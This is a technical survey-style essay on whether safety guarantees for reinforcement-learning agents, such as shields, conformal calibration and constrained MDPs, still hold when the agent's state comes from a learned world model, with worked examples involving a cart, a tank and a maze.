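# Which safety guarantees survive when the state space is learned

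## What a safety guarantee assumes about the state

A safety guarantee is a mathematical statement that a machine, such as a robot arm or a self-driving car, will avoid the situations its designers count as failures. Several branches of engineering and computer science produce such statements. Reachability analysis and barrier functions identify the situations from which a machine can still avoid failure. Model checking exhaustively searches a finite model of the machine, and shielding uses a similar search to block unsafe actions while the machine runs. Constrained Markov decision processes limit total harm, robust planning allows for prediction errors, and neural network verification bounds the outputs a network can produce.

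These methods were developed for descriptions that a person wrote by hand, with variables such as position, speed or temperature and equations for how they change. Many newer agents have no such list of variables. A neural network turns camera images into a vector of numbers, a second network predicts how the vector will change, and the agent plans with the predictions. Nobody chose what the numbers stand for, and a proof about them can be correct without protecting the physical machine. For each method, we therefore need to check which assumptions still hold when the description is learned.

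### States, policies and specifications

The state of a system is what one needs to know now to predict what it will do next, given the actions it takes. For a cart rolling along a track towards a wall, the distance to the wall and the speed are enough. The state space is the set of all situations that a model of the system can distinguish, which here is all pairs of a distance and a speed. This state is hand-specified because a person picked the two variables.

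The usual model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, an initial state, the actions available in each state, and a transition function, which gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The model assumes the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

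An agent can rarely access the state directly and instead receives an observation, such as a camera image. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) describe this with two equations, x′ = f(x, u, w) for the next state and y = h(x, v) for the observation, where x is the current state, u the action, w a disturbance and v sensor noise. The function f describes the dynamics and h the sensors. Many problems in their field assume that the agent measures x directly. An agent that measures only y also has to infer the state.

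Someone also has to label which states are unsafe. These states form the failure set, which for the cart is every state where it touches the wall. A safety specification uses such labels to state a rule about whole runs, such as "never touch the wall". Goodall and colleagues define safe learning as finding the best policy among those that satisfy the specification.

### Where learned states come from

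An encoder is a learned function that turns an observation into a latent state, a vector of numbers that replaces a hand-specified state. A world model combines an encoder with a learned rule that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Researchers train world models in two main ways.

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer, which learns by reconstructing its input. An encoder compresses each image, a recurrent network carries memory from step to step, and a decoder redraws the image from the compressed version and the memory. Training reduces errors in the redrawn image, which pushes the encoder to keep visual detail. With a single configuration, Dreamer outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks and collected diamonds in *Minecraft* without human examples.

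The alternative is to predict the next latent state without redrawing the image, as a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) does ("embedding" is another word for the latent vector). These models are prone to collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to the same vector and prediction becomes trivially perfect. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a penalty that pushes the distribution of latent vectors towards a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids it by freezing DINOv2, an existing general-purpose image encoder, and training only the predictor.

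None of these training objectives includes safety. A reconstructed image can be nearly perfect but omit the few pixels that show a hazard, and a latent state can be easy to predict because the encoder dropped whatever was hard to predict.

### A theorem about a model, and a claim that the model fits

A safety guarantee has two parts, which need different kinds of evidence. The first is a theorem about a model. If a model cart brakes at a constant rate a from speed v, it travels v²/(2a) before it stops, so it can stop in time from every state in which v²/(2a) is smaller than the distance to the wall. The second part is the claim that the model fits the world, meaning that the brakes deliver that rate, the wheels do not slip, and the speedometer is right. Transfer is the step from the theorem to the same statement about the real cart.

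An engineer can test the fit of a hand-specified model one variable at a time. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, describe how learned models differ. When a designer has listed the variables, uncertainty concerns "known unknowns", quantities that the sensors may not show but the model includes, so an estimator can track how uncertain their values are. A latent state may not include such a quantity at all. In their experiments, a robot with an ordinary camera failed to perceive that a pan of wax was overheating. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, describes the same difficulty from the perspective of safety engineering. An assessor wants explicit operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints, but world models usually do not contain them, and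 accurate predictions on test data do not supply them.

Four premises have to hold before a guarantee reaches the real system:

1. The state holds everything relevant to safety.
2. The labels mark unsafe states correctly.
3. The dynamics are known, or their error has a known bound.
4. The computation is sound, so that whatever it declares safe is safe in the model.

Learning the state undermines the assumption that it is complete more than any other assumption. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that the standard JEPA objective can reach its minimum while the encoder drops every unstable mode. An unstable mode is a direction in which a small disturbance grows unless a controller corrects it, like the tilt of a balanced pole. Suppose a linear system's state splits into an unstable part and a stable part that evolves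 without any influence from the unstable one, and the encoder keeps only the stable part. The predictor then makes no errors, because the stable part's future depends only on its current value and the actions. If the stable part has a Gaussian distribution in the data, rescaling it also satisfies the anti-collapse penalty. But a controller that relies on this encoding has no information about the unstable part, so it can't correct disturbances there. The proof shows that such an encoder can exist, not that training will find it. However, when Toso and colleagues trained on a small synthetic system and on a linearised cart with a pole, the learned unstable direction was well off the true one, and the controllers built on it failed to stabilise either system.

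When the state is specified by hand, the failure set can be a formula that anyone can inspect. On a latent state, the failure set is usually represented by a classifier, which learns any mistakes in its training labels. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) steer a simulated ball through a maze, five pushes at a time. They label an action a hazard if the ball touches a wall or a block during the pushes or the braking that follows. An earlier version of their labels missed contacts during the pushes. They trained all their encoders and classifiers on that version and evaluated them on the corrected one.

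Schoellig and colleagues separate the textbook case, in which an engineer knows the dynamics exactly, from cases in which the model error enters as a bounded disturbance or as a probability distribution. By default, a learned world model comes with neither a bound on its error nor a distribution over it. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) points out that the model's errors can carry over into the safety values that a filter computes from it. Maes and colleagues note that errors also build up when a predictor runs on its own outputs, so its predictions drift further over longer horizons.

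It is easiest to ensure that the computation is sound when the state space is small. Linear programming solves a constrained MDP exactly, but Goodall and colleagues say it becomes intractable somewhere between roughly 10,000 and 100,000 states, and a single 64-by-64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers. Methods for learned states therefore tend to train another network to approximate the answer, and the proof for the exact answer does not cover the approximation. Kim and colleagues trained their reachability filters by reinforcement learning, saw minor instabilities, and reported results from the best saved version of each filter, which was not necessarily the last.

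### The cart and the wall

A cart is 1 m from a wall and can brake at up to 2 m/s². At 1 m/s it needs 1²/4 = 0.25 m to stop, which leaves 0.75 m to spare. At 3 m/s it needs 3²/4 = 2.25 m, so it will hit the wall even under full braking.

If an encoder keeps only the position, both carts have the latent state "1 m". A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces or corrects it if it would lead to failure. A filter that reads only this latent state has to treat the two carts alike, so it is wrong about the fast cart if it rates 1 m as safe and wrong about the slow one if it rates 1 m as unsafe. More data or a better classifier will not help, because the two inputs are identical.

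The fiber of a latent state is the set of all physical states that the encoder maps to it. For example, the fiber over "1 m" contains the cart at every possible speed. In symbols, if g turns a state x into an observation and E is the encoder, the fiber over z is the set of all x with E(g(x)) = z. Mootz and colleagues state the cart's problem in general form: if a fiber contains one state from which an action is safe and another from which the same action is hazardous, then every filter that reads only the latent state and the action errs on at least one of them. They also distinguish information the camera doesn't capture, which no encoder can recover, from information one encoder discards, which another encoder reading the same image may recover.

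Passing the fast cart is unsound, while stopping the slow one is only conservative, which is sometimes acceptable. Suppose the cart cannot exceed 3 m/s. A filter that brakes 2.25 m from the wall is then sound using position alone, although a cart moving at 1 m/s will stop 2 m short of the wall and never get closer. If the cart had no top speed, no braking distance would be enough to guarantee safety. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) uses the term "fiber defect" for the amount by which safety can fall along a fiber. Its own example is an encoder that keeps one of two coordinates. Whether a lost variable matters also depends on the specification, since position alone is enough to tell whether the cart is touching the wall now.

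Giving the encoder two frames lets it infer speed from the shift between them. Toso and colleagues do this, and Dreamer's running memory and DINO-WM's history of past latent states can serve the same purpose. But information in the input may not reach the latent state. In the maze experiment, which uses the world model of Toso and colleagues, Mootz and colleagues rendered 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the position of one block, which makes the same pushes hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. Although the block appears in the images, the latent states of the two scenes in a pair were typically about a hundred-thousandth as far apart as those of scenes from different pairs, and the filter failed to distinguish the two scenes in any pair. A filter using a separate encoder, which the team trained only on the safety labels, distinguished them in 86% of pairs.

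The failure occurs even though that world model already includes a remedy for lost unstable modes, an extra loss that trains the network to reconstruct the actions from the latent states before and after them. This loss helps preserve information about what the actions can move. Pushing the ball does not move the block, so the loss probably does little to preserve information about the block. One maze and one world model are not enough to show how often this happens, but they do show that it can happen without a contrived encoder.

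### How strong a guarantee is

Even with all four premises in place, guarantees differ in strength. Brunke and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, rank three levels: hard constraints, then probabilistic ones, then soft ones. For learned states the middle level needs splitting, because a probability can refer to quite different things. From strongest to weakest:

| Kind of guarantee | What it would state for the cart | What it needs |
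|---|---|---|
| Worst case | The cart never hits the wall under any disturbance within stated limits | Limits on error and disturbance that hold without exception |
| Probability within a known model | The cart gets through a whole run without contact with probability at least 99% | Correct transition probabilities |
| PAC ("probably approximately correct") | With 95% confidence in the sample, at most 1% of runs end in contact | Sample runs drawn independently from the conditions of use |
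| Marginal | The filter accepts the next hazard with probability at most 5%, averaged over possible calibration sets | Exchangeability, explained below |
| Expected or long-run average | Contacts stay within a budget on average | An accurate estimate of the average |

The period a probability covers matters as much as its size. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the agent to stay in the safe set over the entire horizon with probability at least 1 − δ. A 2% bound on the chance of leaving the safe set at each action is far weaker, because over 60 actions the bounds add up to 120%, which places no limit on the total risk.

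A limit on the average is weaker still, because it does not determine how the harm is spread across runs. A constrained MDP assigns a cost to each step and requires the expected total to stay below a budget d. With a budget of 0.1 contacts per run, a policy may touch the wall once in every 10 runs, or ten times in one run out of every 100. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) reports that methods of this family often struggle to limit the probability of reaching unsafe states. A limit on expected cost can, however, also limit the probability of failure. If every failed run has a total cost of at least 1, an expected cost of at most 0.1 means that no more than 10% of runs fail. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a suitable choice of cost can imply the probabilistic constraint, though the two are not equivalent.

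The order above ranks the statements themselves and is a poor guide to their value on a given machine. A worst-case theorem needs an error bound that holds without exception, and there may be no such bound for a learned world model. Weaker guarantees can require less. According to the survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), methods with soft constraints need no explicit model of the agent or its environment, which helps explain why most research on safe reinforcement learning uses them.

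### Conformal calibration and exchangeability

Conformal calibration uses held-out data to set a threshold that a new case of the same kind will cross with at most a chosen probability. It works with any latent state and any score, even a poor one, which makes it the most portable of the tools for learned states.

Suppose a filter gives every proposed action a hazard score and refuses the action when the score reaches a threshold. The designer wants it to accept at most 5% of true hazards and has 99 recorded hazards that were not used in training. The designer scores all 99 and uses the fifth smallest score as the threshold. If a new hazard is the same kind of case as these, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The filter wrongly accepts it only if it lands in one of the lowest five, which happens with probability 5 in 100. In general, to accept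 at most a fraction δ of hazards, a designer with n recorded hazards uses the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down.

Since k must be at least 1, a 5% level needs at least 19 recorded hazards, a 1% level needs 99, and a level of one in a million needs 999,999. Failures that nobody wants to cause even once will rarely be recorded often enough to support the stricter levels.

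The 5% is also marginal, meaning that it averages over the calibration set as well as the new case. If the draws are independent and no scores tie, then by the binomial distribution roughly one calibration set of 99 in ten produces a filter that accepts more than 8% of hazards. A designer who wants a PAC guarantee from the same data can set the threshold at the second smallest score instead of the fifth. The filter then accepts less than 5% of hazards with about 96% confidence, but it also refuses more safe actions.

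The guarantee also averages over kinds of hazard. In the maze, Mootz and colleagues calibrated at 2% using one hazard from each of 598 episodes, so the threshold was the 11th smallest score. The filter on the world model's latent state accepted 1.8% of all test hazards, which is within the bound and in line with the theory. But it accepted 15.3% of the hazards that existed only because of the block, which the latent state does not capture.

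The argument about the hundredth hazard assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Exchangeability holds when all the cases come independently from one distribution and the designer fixed the encoder and the score before looking at the calibration data. Neighbouring moments in an episode are too similar to count as independent draws, which is a good reason to take only one hazard per episode.

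An agent that changes its own data can break the condition. Suppose the designer calibrates the cart's filter on runs with random pushes, where most hazards are carts moving slightly too fast to stop. The agent then learns that speed earns reward, and its hazards now arrive at 3 m/s, so the calibration scores no longer represent the scores of the hazards it meets. A planner that searches hundreds of action sequences for one the filter will accept causes a worse problem, because it is more likely to select hazards that the score underrates. The world model may also be less accurate in these states. Zhou and colleagues observe that a model trained while a policy collects its data is accurate only in the region that policy covers.

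The maze filters' thresholds were set using random actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to actions proposed by a planner for future work. Adaptive conformal inference is one existing way around this problem. It keeps adjusting the threshold as errors occur and does not need exchangeability, but it bounds only the long-run average error rate, so the errors it allows can still occur close together.

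## Shielding: from a hand-built abstraction to a learned world model

A shield is a safety filter that an algorithm computes from a written rule and a model of the agent's surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and may have to take a dangerous action to find out that it is dangerous. One version of the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other lets the agent choose and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. In both versions, safety depends on the shield and its model, even if the agent's policy is poor.

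### The original construction

One example from Alshiekh and colleagues is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and a closed valve lets in nothing. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent tries to save energy, but it has to learn how the heater's consumption depends on the water level because nobody knows this in advance.

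The designer first writes the rule in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as G ("at every step from now on") and X ("at the next step"). For example, G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) forbids a tank from running dry or overflowing. The rule has to be a safety specification, which means that any run that breaks it does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "The tank eventually fills" is not one, because a run that has not complied yet may still do so.

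An algorithm then translates the formula into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads a run step by step and records the information needed to check the rule, which here includes the time since the valve last switched. A run satisfies the rule exactly when the automaton never enters one of its unsafe states.

The designer also supplies an abstraction of the tank. An observer function maps each real state to a label, such as a one-litre band of water levels, and a second automaton specifies which labels can follow which after each action. The automaton needs no probabilities, but it has to be conservative, meaning that it permits every run the real tank can produce. It may also permit runs that never happen.

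The algorithm uses the two automata to build a safety game between the system and the environment. The system chooses actions, and the environment chooses among the outcomes that the abstraction permits. The system wins if the play never enters an unsafe state. To solve the game, the algorithm starts with all the safe states and repeatedly deletes any in which some move by the environment leaves the system without an action that stays inside the set. When there are no more states to delete, the remaining ones form the winning region, from which the system can stay safe forever. The shield allows exactly those actions that keep the play inside this region.

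For the tank, opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 litres if nobody draws water. The shield therefore allows opening only below 94 litres. After the valve closes, the tank can lose up to 3 litres before the valve may open again, so the shield allows closing only above 3 litres. Rounding the levels into bands shifts both limits slightly. The limits are not in the specification but come from looking ahead to a point where the controller would have no safe move left.

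### What the theorem needs from the abstraction

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) summarises the classical guarantee. If the system starts in a safe state, it never reaches an unsafe one, whatever policy the agent follows. The shield is also maximally permissive, so it never blocks an agent that already obeys the rule. The safety part follows by induction, because the play starts in the winning region, every allowed action keeps it there, and that region contains no unsafe states.

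The induction carries over to the real tank only because the abstraction allows everything the real tank can do. If the valve sometimes lets in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres may bring the level to 102 litres three seconds later and overflow the tank, even though the theorem about the game is still true.

A hand-built abstraction merges states on purpose, so each of its labels, like a latent state, covers a set of underlying states (its fiber). The designer has to account for every state in that set, for instance by making the shield brake early enough for the fastest possible cart. A learned encoder comes with no such analysis of the states it merges.

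The game covers only what matters to the rule, so its size does not grow with the rest of the system. Alshiekh and colleagues can therefore shield agents whose full state space is far too large to search. But someone still has to know which variables matter to the rule and how they can change.

### Looking ahead in a learned model

He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, replaced the hand-built abstraction with the world model of an early version of Dreamer, a method they call latent shielding. They train a classifier on recorded violations to label each latent state safe or unsafe. When the policy proposes an action, the shield samples up to 20 possible futures in the world model, each two steps long in a grid world and six in a driving task. If too many of them contain an unsafe state, the shield tries other actions until it finds a safe future, or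 acts at random if it finds none.

In a grid world that the agent sees as 64-by-64 images, with a new layout each time, an unshielded Dreamer agent entered forbidden squares 33.7 times per 500-step episode after training. The latent shield reduced that to 4.5. A shield that looked ahead in the game's own simulator allowed no violations. The difference between the two shields can't be attributed to world-model error alone, since the simulator-based shield also searched every future instead of sampling a few. During training, the latent shield hardly helped on these layouts, with 14,018 violations against 15,309 without it. The agent has to enter forbidden squares before the classifier can learn what they look like.

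If the classifier starts out labelling every state unsafe, the shield also stops the agent from collecting the data needed to correct it, so He and colleagues switch the shield on gradually. They state that their method does not guarantee safety under the true dynamics and that safety depends on how accurately the world model captures those dynamics.

### Two theorems, and the accuracy the second one requires

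In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) added a backup policy, trained to minimise violations, that takes over when the shield rejects an action. They also added critics, networks that estimate the cost of events beyond the end of a sampled future. Their guarantee assumed perfect knowledge of the dynamics, and they left learned dynamics for later work. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) addressed that case in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, using DreamerV3 as the world model.

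Both results concern the probability that the next n steps are all safe, which should be at least 1 − Δ. The shield samples m futures and counts the safe ones. In the 2024 paper, Δ is 0.1 and the permitted estimation error ε is 0.09. The shield accepts an action only if the fraction of safe futures is at least 1 − 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.99, so at most five of 512 sampled futures may contain a violation.

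The first theorem assumes that the futures come from the true transition system. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent samples strays from its expected value, then gives the number needed. The estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For δ = 0.01 this is 328 futures, so 512 are more than enough. But the theorem only covers sampling error, and the learned model may still be inaccurate.

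The second theorem uses futures sampled from the learned model and adds a condition. At every state, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution over next states and the learned one must be at most ε²/(2n²). KL divergence measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another, and it is zero when they are identical. If it is at most α, then by Pinsker's inequality the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event differ by at most √(α/2). Over n steps these differences add up to at most n√(α/2), which the condition limits to ε/2. The other half of the permitted error is left for sampling, which raises the number of futures needed to 2 ln(2/δ)/ε², or 1,309.

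The 512 futures in the experiments do not meet this second bound. Giving sampling a larger share of the error would make 512 enough, but the model would then have to meet a limit about six times stricter.

For a horizon of 20 steps, the required accuracy is

0.09² / (2 × 20²) ≈ 0.00001 nats,

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. A model that meets this limit is never wrong by more than 0.225 percentage points about the probability of any event at the next step. If the next state has a Gaussian distribution whose spread the model already gets right, the predicted mean has to lie within 0.45% of one standard deviation of the true mean. At the 30-step look-ahead that the paper uses, the limit falls to about 0.0000045 nats.

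It is hard to see how anyone could check this condition for a world model learned from images, because it covers every state and test data yield only an average over the states the agent visited. Even for one state, suppose the model treats some event as impossible. A tester would need about 1,330 trials from that state without seeing the event to rule out, with 95% confidence, that it occurs more than 0.225% of the time, but a continuous system almost never returns to exactly the same state. Goodall and Belardinelli call the condition "quite strong" and say it may hold only once the agent has explored the whole state space well. They add that accuracy in the part of the state space that matters for safety may be enough. For some simple families of dynamics, such as linear systems, other researchers have worked out how much data suffices.

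A third theorem extends the result to agents that observe only images. It assumes that the latent state contains all the information in the agent's history about the physical state. Under this assumption, the mismatch between predictions of the physical state is no larger than the mismatch between predictions of the latent state. Dreamer is trained to reduce the latent mismatch by comparing the latent state it predicts with the one it infers after receiving the next image. But an encoder that drops an obstacle, as in the maze of Mootz and colleagues, can still predict its own latent states well, so a low training loss is not evidence that the assumption holds.

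Even if all the conditions held, the guarantee would cover only the look-ahead. A policy with a 0.3% chance of failure at every step stays within the 10% limit over any 30 steps, yet it fails in 95% of 1,000-step episodes. Once the shield rejects an action, safety also depends on the backup policy, a trained network that may not have converged.

### Results in Safety Gym

Safety Gym is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding marked hazards. Goodall and Belardinelli gave the agent 64-by-64 images and compared their shield with DreamerV3 plus a Lagrangian penalty, a common way to train under a safety constraint. The table shows averages over five runs for the version of their shield with the fewest violations.

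| Task | Training frames | Violations, shield | Violations, penalty only | Reward, shield | Reward, penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.5 million | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

The shield reduced violations by 43% to 63%, with some loss of reward. Thousands of violations remained, many of them presumably from early training, when the world model was still poor. The experiment supports the idea that looking ahead in a learned model can reduce harm, but it doesn't test the second theorem, because nobody measured whether the model met the accuracy condition.

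The shield also did not work well alone. The policy kept proposing the shortest route through a hazard and the shield kept braking, so results varied widely between runs. All the shielded agents in the comparison therefore also train with a penalty for violations. In longer runs of 10 million frames, the agent in the table, which uses the simplest penalty, appeared to diverge, while agents with two more elaborate penalties stayed stable.

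### Learning the probabilities with a guarantee

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) returns to a finite set of abstract states and learns only the transition probabilities between them. For each abstract state and action, the method draws samples from a simulator, counts where the system goes next, and puts a confidence interval around each probability. Together, the intervals define a robust MDP, an MDP with a set of possible transition probabilities in place of a single value. With high confidence, the true probabilities lie in that set.

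The width of the intervals depends heavily on the number of samples. In an abstraction with 1,000 possible transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval may fail with probability 0.00005. A transition that never occurs in 10 samples could then still have a probability of up to 65%. After 1,000 samples the upper limit is about 1%, and after 20,000 it is about 0.05%. The limit never reaches zero, so sampling alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible. The designer has to know which transitions exist, or a minimum probability that every existing transition exceeds.

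The algorithm then assumes an adversary that picks, at every step, the probabilities within the intervals that are worst for safety. It computes a number β against this adversary for each pair of an abstract state and a state of the rule's automaton. β is an upper bound on the probability of breaking the rule if the agent acts as safely as it can from there. It equals 1 wherever the rule is already broken.

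The shield enforces the limit with a violation budget. If the rule may fail with probability at most p, the agent starts with a budget of p. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also gives each possible next state a budget of at least that state's β. The shield allows the choice only if the expected next budget, under the worst probabilities the adversary can choose, does not exceed the current one.

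Suppose the agent has a budget of 5% and considers an action that leads to a risky state with probability at most 10% and otherwise to a calm one. It assigns a budget of 30% to the risky state and 2% to the calm one. The worst-case expectation is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%, so the shield allows the action. With fewer samples, the upper limit on the probability of reaching the risky state might be 20%. The expectation would then be 7.6%, and the shield would block the action. The expected budget can never grow and a violation requires a budget of 100%, so the probability of a violation can never exceed the initial budget p.

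Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, at the confidence level of the intervals, every policy the shield allows meets the limit on the true MDP, both during and after training. The intervals shrink as samples accumulate, and under further conditions the best allowed policy approaches the best safe one. Unlike the accuracy condition on DreamerV3, this guarantee from learned dynamics rests on something that can be counted, the number of samples.

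The guarantee also depends on the designer supplying a map from real states to a finite set of abstract ones, and correct labels for those abstract states. The proof treats the abstract system as an MDP, so each abstract state and action must have one true set of transition probabilities. Suppose the map for the cart keeps only position, and one cart in 100 at the 1 m mark is moving at 3 m/s. In samples, full braking from there ends in contact about 1% of the time, and the interval narrows around 1% as more samples are added. The fast cart is certain to make contact, but the adversary cannot choose 100% because that lies outside the interval. If the agent then learns to drive faster, 1% is no longer correct even as an average.

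The experiments cover two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and *Pacman*, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compare their robust shields with ones built on point estimates, which take the observed frequency as the true probability. The robust shields met the required safety probability throughout, but with few samples the intervals in one *Pacman* variant were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. The shields built on point estimates often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples they frequently fell below the required safety, because a point estimate can understate the risk. If an action fails 5% of the time, 10 trials show no failure in about 60% of cases, and the estimated failure probability is then zero.

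The evaluation is small, with 15 episodes per configuration and three random seeds. Even 45 episodes without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true violation rate is below about 6%, so the proof is the main reason to trust the robust shields.

### Shields that learn while the agent acts

A simulator that can start from any chosen state is not always available. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works without one. The agent knows the states and which transitions are possible, and it learns the probabilities as it acts. By default, the method re-estimates the model and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it allows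 those close to the safest.

With this way of learning, a cautious shield blocks actions it has little data on, so the agent never collects the data that would show them to be safe. To address this, the team lets the agent bypass the shield in 5% of steps and pick any action at random. Exploration improved in some environments, but the shield offers no protection during the random steps.

They ran 21 configurations 100 times each, in five environments with between 202 and 2,000 states. How far the shield looked ahead made a large difference in two of the environments. One has a safe road and a more rewarding risky road, each 100 steps long. Shields that looked ahead 75 steps or less let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. No episodes were unsafe when the shield looked ahead 100 steps or more. In the other environment, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity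 well, unsafe episodes fell from 47.1% with a 6-step look-ahead to 4.0% with 100 steps and 1.5% with 200. The average reward also fell, from 24.6 to 8.3 and then 1.2.

The results were less reassuring for an aircraft that has to avoid another plane. About 8% of episodes under the final policy were unsafe, regardless of how many steps ahead the shield checked. The other plane moves at random, so its behaviour takes more data to learn, and the shield mostly had to fall back on the least bad actions. Updating the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes from 7.0% to 12.9%. In the gravity environment, more frequent updates reduced unsafe episodes, and the team found no interval that was best in every environment.

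Most of these runs have no statistical guarantee. Of the three estimators that Brorholt and colleagues compare, only the one with PAC intervals gives guarantees from finite data. It also needs the most data, and it sometimes failed to produce a usable estimate. Their default estimator's intervals shrink faster but have no such guarantee.

### What a probabilistic shield can guarantee

A classical shield needs only the current state to decide whether to block an action. Heck and colleagues show that the current state is no longer enough once the rule tolerates some risk. A popular kind of probabilistic shield blocks an action if it raises the probability of failure too far above the minimum achievable from the current state. Such shields don't guarantee any limit on the overall probability of failure, because several actions that each pass the test can together exceed it.

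They also prove that no shield of the usual kind, which uses only the history and the agent's current choice, can be both safe and maximally permissive. For example, suppose a fair coin sends an agent to room A or room B, each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the rule tolerates a 50% chance of death. An agent that would choose the fatal action only in room A obeys the rule, but one that would choose it in both rooms dies for certain. A shield cannot distinguish these agents in room A, because their histories and current choices are the same. If it allows the fatal action in both rooms, it is unsafe, and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with some agent that was obeying the rule.

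The violation budget explains the apparent contradiction with Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, whose shield is safe and, under their conditions, admits every safe policy. Before the coin lands, the agent must divide its budget of 50% between the rooms, for instance 100% for room A and nothing for room B. The shield can then take room B's share into account when it decides what to allow in room A. A shield that checks each action separately, like the one on DreamerV3, has no such division to work from and cannot limit the risk of a whole run in this way.

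As a different compromise, Heck and colleagues propose shields that start strict and gradually permit more, based on logged histories of states and choices, while remaining provably safe. In their experiments, these were much more permissive than the other safe shields, though building them can require large logs. All of this assumes the MDP is known exactly.

### Who supplies the abstract states

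These methods keep a guarantee only when a person supplies the states. The robust shield starts from a given finite abstraction, and the adaptive shield from a given state space and transition graph. Latent shielding and its successor on DreamerV3 also learn the states, and their guarantees either disappear or depend on a model accuracy that nobody can check. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues similarly note that earlier shields on learned dynamics generally lack guarantees from finite data.

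The map from images to abstract states therefore remains unverified. Counting transitions does not reveal when the map merges a safe situation with a dangerous one, because the counts look equally orderly either way. Some researchers learn finite abstractions from data, in which case the map itself needs verifying. Until someone verifies it, a robust shield can guarantee the transition probabilities it learned, but not that the agent is in the abstract state the map assigns.

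## Constrained Markov decision processes with learned states

A shield checks each action, while a constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) limits a policy's expected total cost. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) define the problem as finding the policy π with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost J(π) is at most a limit d. Both totals usually include a discount factor γ just below 1, so a cost t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as a cost now.

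### The linear program for a known model

Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference for the case in which the MDP is finite and its transition probabilities are known. A linear program then solves the problem exactly. Its unknowns are the state-action frequencies ρ(s, a), the share of discounted time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. The program is to

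maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)d

and, for every state s′, Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a),

where no ρ is negative, r and c are the reward and cost, and μ gives the probabilities of the starting states. The last condition says that the time spent in a state has to match the rate at which the agent starts or arrives there. Dividing each ρ(s, a) by the total for its state gives the policy. If the model is correct, no other policy within the limit has a higher expected reward.

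Suppose a delivery cart can take a fast route, with a reward of 10 and 0.3 expected contacts with the wall, or a slow route, with a reward of 6 and no contacts. The limit is 0.1 expected contacts per run. The best policy takes the fast route on a third of its runs, which gives an expected reward of 7.33 and exactly 0.1 expected contacts. On the fast runs, expected contacts are three times the limit. Because the constraint limits only the average, the 0.3 could also come from one fast run in 1,000 that scrapes the wall 300 times.

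### Putting a price on cost

When there are too many states for linear programming, Lagrangian methods replace the limit on cost with a penalty. The agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Goodall and Belardinelli combined this kind of penalty with their shield.

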